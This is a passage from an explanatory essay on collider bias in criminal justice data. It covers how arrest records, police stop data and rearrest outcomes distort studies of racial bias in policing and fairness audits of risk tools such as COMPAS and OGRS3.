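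A direct test would compare self-reported offending among people with the same arrest record from heavily and lightly policed places. Houlihan's analysis instead holds offending fixed and estimates how arrest varies by place. It can show that place affects arrest, but not that the link between place and offending reverses among people with the same arrest record, because that also depends on how offending differs between places. None of the studies above makes the direct comparison, and published examples are hard to find.

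Data for measuring these links exist. The survey Houlihan used records both offending and arrests, as does Pathways to Desistance, a study that followed serious young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix. In Chicago, *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* links interviews with 1,057 people from a representative sample of neighbourhoods to arrest records for all of Illinois. But researchers usually lack a measure of policing intensity that does not come from arrests, like the one Cai and colleagues had for speeding. Without one, a researcher who labels places with many arrests as "heavily policed" will include places where people offend more.

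van Domburgh, Doreleijers and colleagues (2011), in *Correlates of self-reported offending in children with a first police contact*, come nearest to the right design. All the children in their Dutch study had just had their first police arrest, and the researchers compared those from poorer and better-off neighbourhoods. They found few differences between neighbourhoods in how common the risk factors for offending were. If children in better-off areas had to offend much more before the police caught them, we might expect to see more serious problems among them at first arrest. But risk factors are not offences, and a neighbourhood's wealth is only a loose guide to how the police work there.

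Even a well-designed test would depend on accurate self-reports. People conceal, exaggerate and forget offences (*Labeling and intergenerational transmission of crime*). They are less willing to admit fraud and sexual offences and more likely to exaggerate violence. The strongest evidence that self-reports are accurate comes from white males surveyed at regular intervals as they grew up, so it is little help in judging answers across neighbourhoods that differ in race and in trust of the police.

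Reports of arrests are unreliable too. *Examining the Divergence Across Self-Report and Official Data Sources* (2006), by the sociologist David Kirk, compares young Chicagoans' own accounts of their arrests with official records. Many reported an arrest that was not in the records, and many others did not report one that was. Neighbourhood disadvantage had a similar link with arrest in both sources, which is some reassurance about Houlihan's use of self-reported arrests.

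If everyone understates their offending by the same proportion, the test still gives the right sign. But people in heavily policed places may conceal more because they trust officials less. If they understated their offending by an extra 10%, people with equal records would appear to differ by 10% even if they had offended equally. That is more than twice the 4% gap calculated above for central cities, so a small reversal in survey answers would be weak evidence of a real reversal.

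Drug tests avoid this problem for one type of offence. *Community context and individual factors associated with arrests among young men* compared communities in a South African township. In the five with the most arrests, 41.0% of young men had been arrested, compared with 23.8% in the five with the fewest. More of the men in the high-arrest communities tested positive for cannabis and methamphetamine. Arrests and drug use were positively associated across the whole population, which points to a positive β. The researchers did not compare men with the same arrest record, but drug tests could be used to do so.

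### Birth year as a second neighbourhood

Birth year can take the place of neighbourhood in the arrest graph. It affects arrest, because police enforcement changes from decade to decade, and it may affect offending. Montana and colleagues' models overpredicted arrest for people born in the mid-1990s, and the error appeared within every racial group and among the people at highest risk.

Sampson (2026), in *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap*, reports that drug arrests in Chicago fell by 90% between 1995 and 2020, and arrests for disorder by nearly 100%. By the age of 20, people born in the mid-1990s had been arrested at half the rate of those born in the early to mid-1980s. The gap remained after Sampson accounted for race, family circumstances, parents' criminality and neighbourhood disadvantage. The fall was largest among the poorest Black youth.

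In *Marked by Time*, Sampson reports that people with high self-control born in the 1980s had the same arrest rate at age 20 as people with low self-control born in the 1990s. Police have a lot of discretion over drug and disorder offences, so the near-disappearance of these arrests suggests that policing became less intense. Offending probably fell too. Sampson notes that the younger group saw less gun violence, used guns less as adults and grew up with less exposure to lead.

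If two people born in 1983 and 1995 have the same record, and only policing changed between their cohorts, the younger person would have offended more, for the same reason as the person from the lightly patrolled neighbourhood. A tool trained on the older cohort could then overpredict the younger person's rearrest and underpredict their offending. If offending also fell, the two changes have opposite effects on this comparison, and we cannot tell from arrest data alone which effect is larger.

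The overprediction would arise even in a tool that ignored past arrests, so it is not itself collider bias. Sampson's models used characteristics such as family poverty, low self-control and living with a single parent. He recommends updating tools more often and notes that New York City used the same pretrial tools for nearly two decades. He also wants models to allow for changes in how risk factors relate to later behaviour. Retraining on recent arrests would bring predictions of rearrest up to date, but a court still could not tell from them whether the drop in arrests reflects less offending or less policing.

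### What an arrest changes

The simple graph omits the effect of a prior record on the chance of arrest. Stolzenberg, D'Alessio and Flexon (2020) estimated this effect in *The Usual Suspects*, using data on crimes reported in Los Angeles County and four Indiana cities between 2003 and 2006. They report that a suspect with a record is about 29 times more likely to be arrested than one without.

That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when arrests are common. Calculated from the study's proportions, the unadjusted arrest rates were about 78% for suspects with a record and 30% for those without. (The 90% and 52% in the article are the shares of arrested and unarrested suspects, respectively, who had a record.) The researchers had information on prior arrests in only 28.5% of cases, presumably those where the police knew who the suspect was.

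There are good reasons to expect some effect of this kind, because the police already hold the fingerprints and photographs of people with records, and some of those people are on probation or parole. But a suspect with a record may also be more likely to be guilty, and the study has no independent measure of guilt. Houlihan, who could adjust for reported offending, found that each one-unit rise on a standardised scale of prior record raised the odds of arrest by 8 or 9%. That analysis covers young people in general, not suspects in reported crimes, so the effect for a typical defendant could lie anywhere between the two studies' estimates.

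Stolzenberg and colleagues also used the prior record to explain a racial difference. In their model without the record, the police were less likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones, but there was no clear difference once they added it. They concluded that earlier studies had gone wrong by omitting the record. But a prior record partly reflects earlier policing, so adding it can create bias as well as remove it. Adding the record also cut the number of cases from 2,053 to 753, so the change in the result could be due to the cases that dropped out.

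An arrest can also change the person. The Chicago and British twin studies described earlier found more offending after contact with the justice system. Prins (2019), in *Criminogenic or Criminalized?*, followed 503 boys from before their first arrest into early adulthood and found that arrests and convictions led to more antisocial attitudes, behaviour and friends. According to Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *What Do Criminal Justice Risk Assessments Actually Assess?*, the boys came from Pittsburgh schools, and one set of models controlled even for unmeasured characteristics that stay constant over a person's life.

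Many risk tools use a person's attitudes and friends as inputs. If an arrest changes these, they are descendants of the arrest record, and a tool that uses them still partly conditions on the record even if it leaves out past arrests. A developer cannot remove the influence of policing just by deleting the arrest count.

Police contact that falls short of arrest may have similar effects. *Police stops to reduce crime*, a review that pools earlier studies, includes four that compared people the police had stopped with people they had not, covering 11,402 people. Self-reported crime and delinquency was about 15 percentage points higher among those who had been stopped. The police do not choose whom to stop at random, so some of this gap may have existed before the stops. If the rest is a real effect, heavy policing itself raises offending, and α and β tend to be high in the same places. That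 makes a reversal less likely than if they were unrelated.

Arrest can also deter offending. *A Large Specific Deterrent Effect of Arrest for Patronizing a Prostitute* found that men arrested for buying sex were less likely to do it again. It also reviewed earlier research on juveniles and young adults, and found that arrest may not deter them and may even slightly increase their offending. Whether arrest increases or reduces offending therefore seems to depend on age and offence. These studies mostly report a single average effect, so they do not show whether the effect differs between neighbourhoods. It would have to differ to change a comparison of people with equal records.

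## The dispute over data that contain only people the police stopped

Researchers have seldom compared the offending of people with equal arrest records, but they have argued at length over a problem with the same structure. They use police records of stops to test whether officers treat Black and white people differently after stopping them. These records include only people who were stopped, and a stop has several causes, so any analysis of the records already conditions on a collider.

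```
race  →  stop   ←  suspicious conduct
race  →  force  ←  suspicious conduct
stop  →  force
```

Suspicious conduct here means anything that makes an officer wary, including a sense of threat that the officer never records. If officers need less cause to stop a Black person than a white person, the Black people in the data will on average have given less cause. Because officers use more force against people who seem threatening, the white people in the data may meet force as often as the Black people, even if officers use force more readily against Black people than against white people who behave the same way.

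### Fryer's findings on force and shootings

The dispute centres on the economist Roland Fryer's *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force* (2019). Part of the paper uses New York police records of about five million pedestrian stops between 2003 and 2013, including the force officers used, which ranged from laying hands on a person to pepper spray. Fryer controlled for many circumstances of each stop. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) write in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that Fryer reported racial bias in nonlethal force but none in lethal force.

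The shooting result was unexpected. An earlier study by Cody Ross had estimated that, relative to population, police were 3.5 times as likely to shoot unarmed Black people as unarmed white people (Fenton, Neil and Frazier, 2020, *The role of collider bias in understanding statistics on racially biased policing*). Ross compared shootings with the population, whereas Fryer compared people who had already come into contact with the police. If officers stop Black people more readily, Fryer's comparison leaves out the part of the difference that comes from those stops.

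Fryer knew of the problem but saw no clear way to measure the resulting bias or correct for it. Knox and colleagues set out to do both.

### Bias that vanishes among the stopped

Fenton and colleagues take a small invented example from the news site FiveThirtyEight and turn it into a Bayesian network (a graph with a table of probabilities for each variable). There are 50 white and 50 Black people, and ten in each group carry contraband. Police stop half of the carriers in each group. Of the 40 people in each group who carry nothing, they stop 15 white people and 25 Black people. The paper's text gives the chance of force against a stopped carrier as 1 in 5, but its results require 4 in 5, so the table uses 4 in 5.

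| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 50 |
| Stopped with contraband | 5 | 5 |
| Stopped without contraband | 15 | 25 |
| Force against carriers | 4 | 4 |
| Force against non-carriers | 4 | 8 |
| Force, share of everyone | 16% | 24% |
| Force, share of those stopped | 40% | 40% |

Black people in this example are 1.5 times as likely as white people to experience force, but the difference disappears in data that contain only people the police stopped. People carrying contraband experience force most often, and they make up 25% of the white people stopped but only 17% of the Black people stopped. Race and contraband are unrelated among all 100 people but become linked among those stopped. By the cross-product test, the link between being Black and carrying contraband is negative because 0.5 × 0.375 is smaller than 0.5 × 0.625.

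An analyst who knows who carried contraband can measure some of the bias. Among stopped people without contraband, officers used force against 32% of Black people and 27% of white people. But the analyst cannot detect the ten extra stops of Black people from any comparison among stopped people. Even if officers had used force in those stops at the white rate, the stops would account for 2.7 of the four extra uses of force.

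### Stops that would not have happened to a white person

Knox and colleagues use the encounter as their unit of analysis. An encounter begins when an officer sees a civilian and usually ends without a stop. For each one, they ask what the officer would have done if a comparable person of another race had been there and behaved the same way. They use the answers to sort encounters into four groups, called principal strata. The last column shows how many of every 50 encounters in the example fall into each group, assuming that officers never stop a white person whom they would have let pass if Black.

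| Group | Would officers stop a Black person? | Would officers stop a white person? | Encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | yes | yes | 20 |
| Racial stop | yes | no | 10 |
| Anti-white stop | no | yes | 0 |
| Never stop | no | no | 20 |

The white people in the file all come from the "always stop" group, while the Black people come from both the "always stop" and "racial stop" groups. The file doesn't show which Black people belong to which group. Comparing the two races therefore means comparing different kinds of encounter, even after controlling for every recorded circumstance.

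The error has a simple form if the question is how much race adds to the chance of force among the Black people in the file:

```
true effect of race  =  gap in the stop data
                        + share of racial stops × rate of force against stopped white people
```

In a racial stop, the police would not have stopped a white person, and so would not have used force. The raw comparison wrongly assigns that white person the average rate of force for stopped white people, and the last term corrects this. In the example, the gap in the data is zero, a third of the stops of Black people are racial stops, and the rate of force against stopped white people is 40%. The true effect is therefore 13.3 percentage points, or four of the 30 stops, which matches the four extra uses of force in the table.

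Neither the share of racial stops nor the white rate of force can be negative, so the raw gap understates the effect whenever both are above zero. Knox and colleagues prove that the bias runs in this direction under four assumptions:

- Every use of force follows a stop that appears in the records.
- Officers never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a minority civilian pass.
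- Force is at least as likely in "always stop" encounters as in racial stops.
- Once the analyst controls for the recorded circumstances, officers meet Black and white people in comparable situations.

The last assumption would fail if police patrolled mostly Black neighbourhoods more heavily and the analyst did not adjust for neighbourhood.

Stop records provide almost no information about the share of racial stops, because nearly any share could have produced the same records. Knox and colleagues therefore took this share from two earlier studies of New York. One compared stops with earlier arrests by race, precinct and type of crime, and its results implied that differences in criminality could not explain 32% of stops of Black people. This figure is probably too low, because heavier policing inflates the arrest counts used as a proxy for criminality, which makes the extra stops look more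 justified than they were.

The other study compared hit rates, the share of stops in which officers found evidence of the suspected offence, and implied that the share of extra stops was at least 34%. In the example, officers find contraband on 17% of stopped Black people and 25% of stopped white people. If the "always stop" group has the white hit rate, at least 32% of the Black people's stops must be extra, even if those extra stops never find anything.

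Using the 32% figure, Knox and colleagues recalculated Fryer's results for New York:

| Effect of race on force | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all force against Black and Hispanic people | 10% | 39% |
| Black and Hispanic people on whom officers laid hands | 75,000 | 307,000 |
| Black and Hispanic people in handcuffs | 10,000 | 56,000 |
| Extra handcuffings of Black people per 1,000 recorded encounters | 3.9 | at least 15.5 |
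| Extra pushes of Hispanic people to a wall per 1,000 recorded encounters | 2.4 | at least 26 |

The last two rows give lower bounds because they cover stops of people of every race. For a stop of a white person, the analyst must also know how often officers use force in "always stop" encounters with minority civilians, and the file doesn't separate those encounters from racial stops.

The recalculation covers only the lesser kinds of force in New York, so it does not test the shooting result. Selection could have hidden a racial bias in shootings, but how much depends on the share of racial encounters in the shooting data, and the New York figures do not include that share.

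### Decisions made after the stop

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* that the problem is narrower than it looks. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads an officer's report on an arrested person and decides whether to press charges. The researcher wants to know whether the prosecutor discriminates, when the officer may already have discriminated in making the arrest.

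The officer perceives the person's race before the arrest, and the prosecutor perceives it afterward. For the question about the prosecutor, the arrest is therefore a background fact, like the person's age. A hypothetical experiment would change only the race stated in the report before the prosecutor reads it. The difference in charging rates would measure discrimination by the prosecutor among arrested people, whatever led to their arrests.

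Without an experiment, a researcher can estimate the same difference by comparing cases with the same recorded facts if two conditions hold. First, among arrested people with the same recorded facts, the race the prosecutor perceives must be unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide the case under either description of race. Gaebler and colleagues call this condition subset ignorability. Second, there must be cases of both races for each set of facts.

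The graph shows why this can succeed. Conditioning on arrest links race to conduct, but conduct reaches the prosecutor only through the report. Holding the report and the person's criminal history fixed therefore closes the path from conduct to the charging decision. The path stays open if the prosecutor also reads witness statements that the researcher never sees, and those statements differ by race. Gaebler and colleagues regard this as ordinary omitted-variable bias, which threatens nearly every observational study.

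They also question whether any analysis can avoid conditioning on earlier events. Knox and colleagues begin their analysis when an officer sees a civilian. But an officer may be patrolling that street because of who lives there, so the people seen are already a selected group. Even an estimate that covers the whole process after one starting point applies only to a selected group if the process is traced back to an earlier one. On this view, the choice of starting point determines the question being studied, and no starting point is statistically better than another.

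This is a strong defence of studies of prosecutors, and perhaps of judges, because they mostly decide from a written file. It is much weaker for studies of police use of force, where the same officer usually decides on the stop and on the force, moments apart. The sense of threat that prompted the stop may also prompt the force without appearing in any report. Gaebler and colleagues accept that this makes discrimination in officers' use of force hard to measure. They allow that the race an officer perceives could sometimes change between the two decisions, for instance if a driver's licence bears a name the officer did not expect.

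Even where the defence holds, the answer covers only one decision. A prosecutor who treats identical reports identically will pass the test even if officers describe Black suspects' conduct more harshly. Gaebler and colleagues say they are not trying to measure that kind of discrimination, or the discrimination that a criminal history may reflect.

Much of the dispute is therefore about which effect to measure. Estimating the effect of race from the first sighting onwards requires outside information about people who were never stopped, while estimating its effect on a later decision requires a record of everything that influenced that decision. Both groups accept that stop records alone cannot give the first estimate, and that their usual starting points leave out where police departments send patrols. They disagree about how often the records are sufficient for the second. Knox and colleagues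 consider it highly implausible that the records are sufficient for studying the use of force, and suspect that their objection applies to many other studies of discrimination.

### Estimating whom the police saw

Later work has mostly looked for the missing information about encounters. Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, replace the difference in rates of force with a ratio, which needs only the racial mix of encounters and not their total number:

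```
causal risk ratio  =  force rate, stopped Black people ÷ force rate, stopped white people
                      × odds that a stopped person is Black ÷ odds that an encountered person is Black
```

In the example, the rates of force are equal, so the first line is 1. The odds are 30 to 20 among the stopped and 1 to 1 among everyone, so their ratio is 1.5, which equals 24% divided by 16%. The method does not require the second or third assumption in the list above.

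For New York, the uncorrected ratio is 1.29. The corrected ratio is 13.6 when survey data on metropolitan-area residents are used in place of data on encounters, and as high as 32.3 with other surveys. These corrected ratios are much larger than those of Knox and colleagues. If 32% of stops of Black people are racial stops, the ratio rises only to 1.29 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.9. A ratio of 13.6 would mean that about nine in ten stops of Black people would not have happened to a white person in the same circumstances.

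Most of the discrepancy probably comes from using residents to stand in for encounters. If police patrol mostly Black neighbourhoods more heavily, they see more Black people than the surveys suggest, and the method counts the effect of the patrols as discrimination within encounters. Any difference in conduct between the groups also affects the ratio. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the effect, although they think it highly implausible that this explains the whole effect. The ratio of 13.6 is better evidence of a large disparity in who experiences force than of how officers treat comparable people.

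Zhao and colleagues also show that an effect measured among stopped people can have the opposite sign to the overall effect. Suppose some people would be stopped only if they were Black, and slightly fewer only if they were white. If most of the people officers meet are white, the stop data will contain many more people from the second group. Being Black can then appear to lower the chance of force in those data, even though it raises both the chance of a stop and the chance of force after it.

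Where people live is also a poor guide to whom the police meet, because people travel. Huang, Beck and Antonelli (2024), in *Causal inference and racial bias in policing*, used anonymous phone data to estimate how much time residents of each New York precinct spend in the others, and from this the racial mix of the people present in each precinct. When they counted only residents, racial bias in the use of force seemed much smaller in precincts with more Black residents, but most of that pattern disappeared when they used the phone data.

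Huang and colleagues then asked whether police treat Black people differently in mostly white neighbourhoods. They estimate that a Black person is 1.38 times as likely to experience force in a precinct where 20% of residents are Black as in one where 80% are. But among Black people whom the police had already stopped, force was less likely in the whiter precincts. They attribute the reversal to the stop itself, because police are more likely to stop a Black person in a mostly white area.

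This is a sign reversal in real data, with neighbourhood as one of the variables, although the outcome is police force, not offending. The result depends on phone data from 2019, several years after the last stops. It also assumes that unmeasured differences between Black people and others, such as differences in conduct, are about the same in every precinct. In the paper's checks, a fairly strong unmeasured cause did not overturn the result, but errors in the data on where people go affected it more.

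Hazlett, McMurry and Shinkre (2026), in *Post-treatment problems*, use no outside data to set limits on the effect of race in encounters where police would stop a person they perceived as a minority. For Black people compared with white people in New York, they find that this effect lies between 6.1 and 23.3 percentage points. The formula for racial stops gives the same limits when the share is set to zero and to one, and gives 11.6 points with the 32% share. An exact figure requires a count of encounters, including those that did not end in a stop.

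Knox and colleagues propose getting such counts from traffic cameras by matching the licence plates of passing cars with records of stops. That design would suit common events such as tickets and searches, but shootings are probably too rare for it.

### Search rates and hit rates in California

Another approach does not require the stopped groups to be comparable. A benchmark test compares how often officers take an action, such as a search, against each group. An outcome test compares how often that action succeeds, such as when a search finds contraband. In *Toward a General Causal Framework for the Study of Racial Bias*, Knox and Mummolo (2020) place both tests in the encounter framework and show that outcome tests can give a minimum size for the bias, as the hit rates did above.

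Each test can mislead when used alone. A group may face more searches because its members give more cause for them. For outcome tests, suppose officers search everyone whose chance of carrying contraband is above 50%, whatever their race. If one group contains more people with a very high chance, searches of that group will succeed more often, and officers will wrongly appear to have been more lenient towards it.

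Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, prove that at least one of the two tests must be right if the share of people at each risk level who belong to a given group steadily rises or steadily falls as risk increases. If both groups also faced the same search threshold, the riskier group would be searched more often, and those searches would succeed at least as often as searches of the other group. A group that is searched more often but with a lower success rate must therefore face a lower threshold.

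They applied the paired test to 2.8 million stops that 56 Californian police agencies made in 2022. It indicated that 33 agencies discriminated against Black people in searches and 32 against Hispanic people, and it was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The outcome test alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people. The condition held approximately in the four kinds of data they checked, including police stops, and the paired test rarely erred in simulations based on those data.

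Unequal stops alone do not invalidate this result, because the test allows the two groups to differ in risk. They would invalidate it if they caused the condition to fail, for example by adding many low-risk people to a group that also has an unusually large share of high-risk people. The test detects discrimination but does not measure its size. It covers only searches after a stop, so an agency that passes may still stop people unfairly.

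### From a stop to an arrest count

Using an arrest count in a risk tool also conditions on a collider, but the corrections for stop data do not transfer to it. Stop data omit the people whom officers encountered but did not stop. An officer who makes no stop uses no force, so the outcome for these people is known, and a count of encounters is enough to fill the gap. In court data, the missing information is how much each person offended. Adding people with no arrests would not show this, because they may have offended often or never. Offending has to be measured separately, such as with a survey or a drug test.

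Developers can remove the arrest count from a model, along with any inputs that depend on it, but they lose any information it carries about offending. Researchers with stop data cannot remove the stop in the same way, because everyone in their data was stopped.

Conditioning on the number of arrests also usually restricts the comparison more than a yes-or-no filter, such as whether police stopped someone. In the count example, the tighter comparison produced a much larger gap in offending.

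Gaebler and colleagues' defence applies to arrest records when the outcome is a decision. If a judge sees only a file showing three arrests, and a researcher sees the same file, the researcher can test whether the judge treats people from two neighbourhoods alike. The way police made those arrests does not bias the test. But when the outcome is reoffending, it depends partly on past offending, which the file records incompletely, so neighbourhood remains linked to future offending among people with the same file.

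Many datasets involve both problems. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' felony data include only people with a current arrest, and their models also hold past arrests fixed. Adding everyone the police did not arrest would remove the selection, but people with the same past arrest record would still differ in their offending.

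## What audits that match people on arrest records miss

A fairness audit usually compares groups while holding some factor fixed. In criminal justice, that factor nearly always depends partly on where the police were.

### Three audits and what each holds fixed

An auditor can match people on their records and check whether those from different groups received the same score or sentence. Pina-Sánchez and Guilfoyle cite a study of this kind by the Ministry of Justice for England and Wales. Among people charged with the same drug offence, with equivalent criminal histories and a similar tendency to plead guilty, ethnic minority offenders had 240% higher odds of a prison sentence than white offenders. By contrast, most figures in the ministry's *Statistics on Ethnicity and the Criminal Justice System, 2022* do not control for geography, offence mix or offender history, and the ministry cautions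 that they cannot show how much of a gap is due to ethnicity.

A calibration audit tests whether people with equal scores later have equal outcomes. If police rearrest 40% of white people and 55% of Black people with a given score, the tool is too lenient on Black people when judged by rearrest.

To compare error rates, an auditor holds the outcome fixed. The auditor compares the share of each group that the tool had labelled high-risk among people the police did not rearrest (the false positive rate), and the share labelled low-risk among people they did rearrest (the false negative rate).

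The dispute over COMPAS was about whether to judge it by its error rates or its calibration. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts how the news organisation ProPublica analysed 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants high-risk. Among those who did, it had labelled 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants low-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that similar proportions of the Black and white defendants it labelled high-risk reoffended. Both were right, because the two standards conflict when groups have different base rates of reoffending. Both sides counted only recorded offences.

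Policing affects the arrest record, the score built on it, and the outcome, which is rearrest. Like the record, rearrest is a collider because it depends on both offending and policing. Among people who were not rearrested, those from heavily policed places will tend to have offended less.

### One score for two people

In the count example, two people each had two past arrests. The one from the lightly policed area had an expected 3.0 offences and 0.30 arrests a year, and the one from the heavily policed area had an expected 1.5 offences and 0.45 arrests. Suppose a developer trains a tool to predict rearrest without using neighbourhood, on data from two areas with equal populations. People with exactly two arrests make up 12.5% of the lightly policed area and 14.1% of the heavily policed one. Across both areas, this group averages 0.38 future arrests a year, so the tool scores both people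 at 0.38.

An auditor who checks calibration on rearrest will find the score too low for the heavily policed person and too high for the other, so the tool will look too lenient on the heavily policed person. An auditor who could observe offending would find the tool too harsh on that person, who commits only 1.5 offences a year, while people with this score average 2.2. The two audits give opposite results at every length of record, because the ratios between the two areas stay the same.

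Matching people on their arrest records finds no unfairness, because the tool uses only the record and so gives people with equal records equal scores. Matching them on past offending shows a disparity. Two people who each committed ten offences in five years would have, on average, one arrest in the lightly policed area and three in the heavily policed one. The tool's score is 0.24 for one arrest and 0.53 for three.

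To compare error rates, suppose the tool labels anyone with two or more arrests high-risk, and the auditor follows everyone for two years.

| | Lightly policed area | Heavily policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, among all residents | 29% | 55% |
| Offended, among all residents | 80% | 80% |
| Rearrested, among people labelled high-risk | 50% | 73% |
| Offences a year, among people labelled high-risk | 4.0 | 3.0 |
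| Labelled high-risk, among people not rearrested | 17% | 33% |
| Labelled high-risk, among people who did not offend | 3% | 14% |
| Labelled low-risk, among people rearrested | 56% | 25% |
| Labelled low-risk, among people who offended | 69% | 33% |

Among people labelled high-risk, the heavily policed have more rearrests but fewer offences than the less policed, so the direction of the calibration gap again depends on which outcome the auditor uses. With either outcome, though, the tool more often wrongly labels heavily policed people high-risk and less often wrongly labels them low-risk.

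The error rates for rearrest have the same pattern as ProPublica's. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote critics who defend COMPAS by attributing the disparity partly to Black defendants' longer arrest records, which predict reoffending, and who say that an auditor must judge false positives against each group's actual rate of reoffending. This defence seems to fit the example, where rearrest is nearly twice as common in the heavily policed area. But offending is equally common in both areas, and the gap in false positives remains because heavier policing has given residents longer records.

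Real groups may also differ in offending, which would explain part of the gap, as the critics argue. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. That claim is too strong for violent crime, where the studies cited earlier support a difference.

Significance tests do not correct for the difference between recorded reoffending and actual offending. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) applies several fairness definitions to models trained on the ProPublica data and checks that any violations are not due to chance. A larger sample makes such a test more precise, but only about recorded reoffending.

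### How race enters the graph

Most audits compare racial groups, not neighbourhoods. Even if race has no effect on offending, it can enter the graph through where people live:

```
race  →  neighbourhood  →  arrest record  ←  offending
```

In a segregated city, race affects neighbourhood, so conditioning on the record opens a path between race and offending.

Suppose 75% of Black residents and 25% of white residents live in the heavily policed area from the count example, and officers treat everyone within an area alike. Both racial groups then average two offences a year. Among people with exactly two arrests, Black people average 1.84 offences a year and white people 2.59. Black people with two arrests will also have about 22% more future arrests (0.42 a year against 0.34). An audit by race therefore has a weaker form of the same problem as an audit by neighbourhood, because race only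 partly predicts where someone lives.

If race acts only through neighbourhood, comparing people with the same record in the same neighbourhood removes the gap. The gap would remain if race also affected the arrest record directly, for example because officers on the same street arrest Black people more readily for the same offence.

The direction of the bias may differ by offence. Fogliato and colleagues' data on violent crime fit the graph without the extra arrow, but arrests were less likely where more offenders were Black. A Black person may therefore have committed more violent offences than a white person with the same arrest record, and matching on that record would hide an error in the other direction.

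### "Same record, same score"

Tools in England and Wales leave race out, and developers also validate them for different ethnic groups, as Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*. One such tool, the third version of the Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS3), estimates the chance of proven reoffending within one and two years. In its article *UK*, the civil liberties group Statewatch lists the tool's inputs as gender, age at the current conviction and at the first sanction, number of previous sanctions, and type of offence.

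Tools like OGRS3 seem fair because two people with the same entries must get the same score, whatever their race or address. Officials also stress consistency. When Computer Weekly asked the Ministry of Justice how it ensured accuracy, a spokesperson said practitioners verify information and follow detailed scoring guidance.

Checking that people with the same arrest record get the same score is a weak test, because every formula that omits race and address passes it. A tool that gave ten points for each arrest for cannabis possession would pass, even if the police searched for cannabis in only one part of the city. The test does rule out one kind of unfairness, in which a person's race itself changes the score.

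In discrimination cases, courts often have to decide a similar question, whether a person would have had a different outcome without the protected characteristic. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022) describe this "but-for" test in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*. The answer depends on what the court imagines changing. If only the race on the form changes, a race-blind tool gives the same score. If the person had grown up as a member of another group, in another neighbourhood, their arrest record and score might both have been different.

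Validation by ethnic group goes further than matching on arrest records, but it uses recorded outcomes. In the Ministry of Justice evaluation *Revalidation*, Craik, Han and colleagues (2024) judged OGRS3 well calibrated overall for people in the prison and probation system in 2018, but they counted reoffending only if it led to a conviction.

An earlier official study by NOMS, the agency that then ran prisons and probation, tested the agency's predictors on 92,514 cases followed for two years and reported calibration by ethnic group. Non-violent reoffending, measured by convictions, was 2.6% below the predicted rate for white people, 2.2% above it for Black people and 3.4% above it for Asian people. Heavier policing of Black and Asian people would produce this pattern, but so would more reoffending, and conviction data cannot separate the two. For violent reoffending, where the police have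 less discretion, the differences between ethnic groups were far smaller.

NOMS recognised that the relationship between proven and actual reoffending may be complex. It considered separate predictors for different groups but decided that the gain in accuracy was too small to justify them. Raising Black and Asian people's scores to match their conviction rates would have improved calibration, but it would have made the scores less accurate as predictions of actual offending if policing explained the gap between scores and convictions.

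Outside researchers can add little without access to the data. *Behind the numbers* (Hamilton and Ugwudike, 2023) reports that for over two decades the government had not let independent scientists analyse the data behind its main assessment system, which incorporates OGRS. The ministry objects that an external evaluation would need access to personal data, including race.

### Adding the missing offences in Harris County

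Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, estimated how much matching on arrests can hide. They used court records from Harris County, Texas, for 1992 to 2012, chosen because each person has a unique identifier that links their cases over time. From the records they calculated four scores:

- **NCA** (New Criminal Arrest), part of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American pretrial tool.
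- **NVCA** (New Violent Criminal Arrest), the assessment's score for violence.
- **VPRAI**, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument.
- **OGRS3**, the tool from England and Wales.

None of the four uses race or ethnicity. The NCA score, for example, adds points for being 22 or younger, a pending charge, past convictions and prison or jail sentences, and missed court dates.

Zilka and colleagues first ran an ordinary audit on 10,000 randomly sampled people, matching them on sex, age (under 30 or not) and number of arrests for each type of offence, with larger numbers grouped into bands. Black people scored higher than matched white people by 0.5 to 2.8% of each tool's range. This small gap remains because the tools use more than arrest counts and the matching is approximate.

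They then estimated the offences missing from the records. For drug offences and drink- or drug-driving, they used a national survey in which people report their own offending and arrests. For theft, assault, robbery and sexual offences, they used a national survey of victims, who describe the offender and say whether the police made an arrest. Dividing a group's arrests by the share of its offences that lead to arrest gives its total offences. If police made 100 arrests in a group for an offence and 5% of those offences led to arrest, the group committed about 2,000 offences, and 1,900 are missing from the records.

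Finally, they distributed the missing offences at random among people of the same age group, sex and race in the file, giving more to people with more arrests for that offence. They then matched people again on arrests and simulated offences combined. The table shows how much higher Black and Hispanic people scored than matched white people, in percentage points of each tool's range.

| Tool | Black, matched on arrests | Black, matched on offending | Hispanic, matched on arrests | Hispanic, matched on offending |
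|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCA | 1.1 | 7.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| NVCA | 0.9 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| OGRS3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| VPRAI | 2.8 | 10.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The gap between Black and white people grew to between 4.5 and about 11 points. On the NCA's scale of 1 to 6, a gap of 7.1 points is about a third of one step. The gap widened most for men. Among people under 30, the NCA gap grew by 8.3 points for men and 1.7 for women, but the increase for women was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

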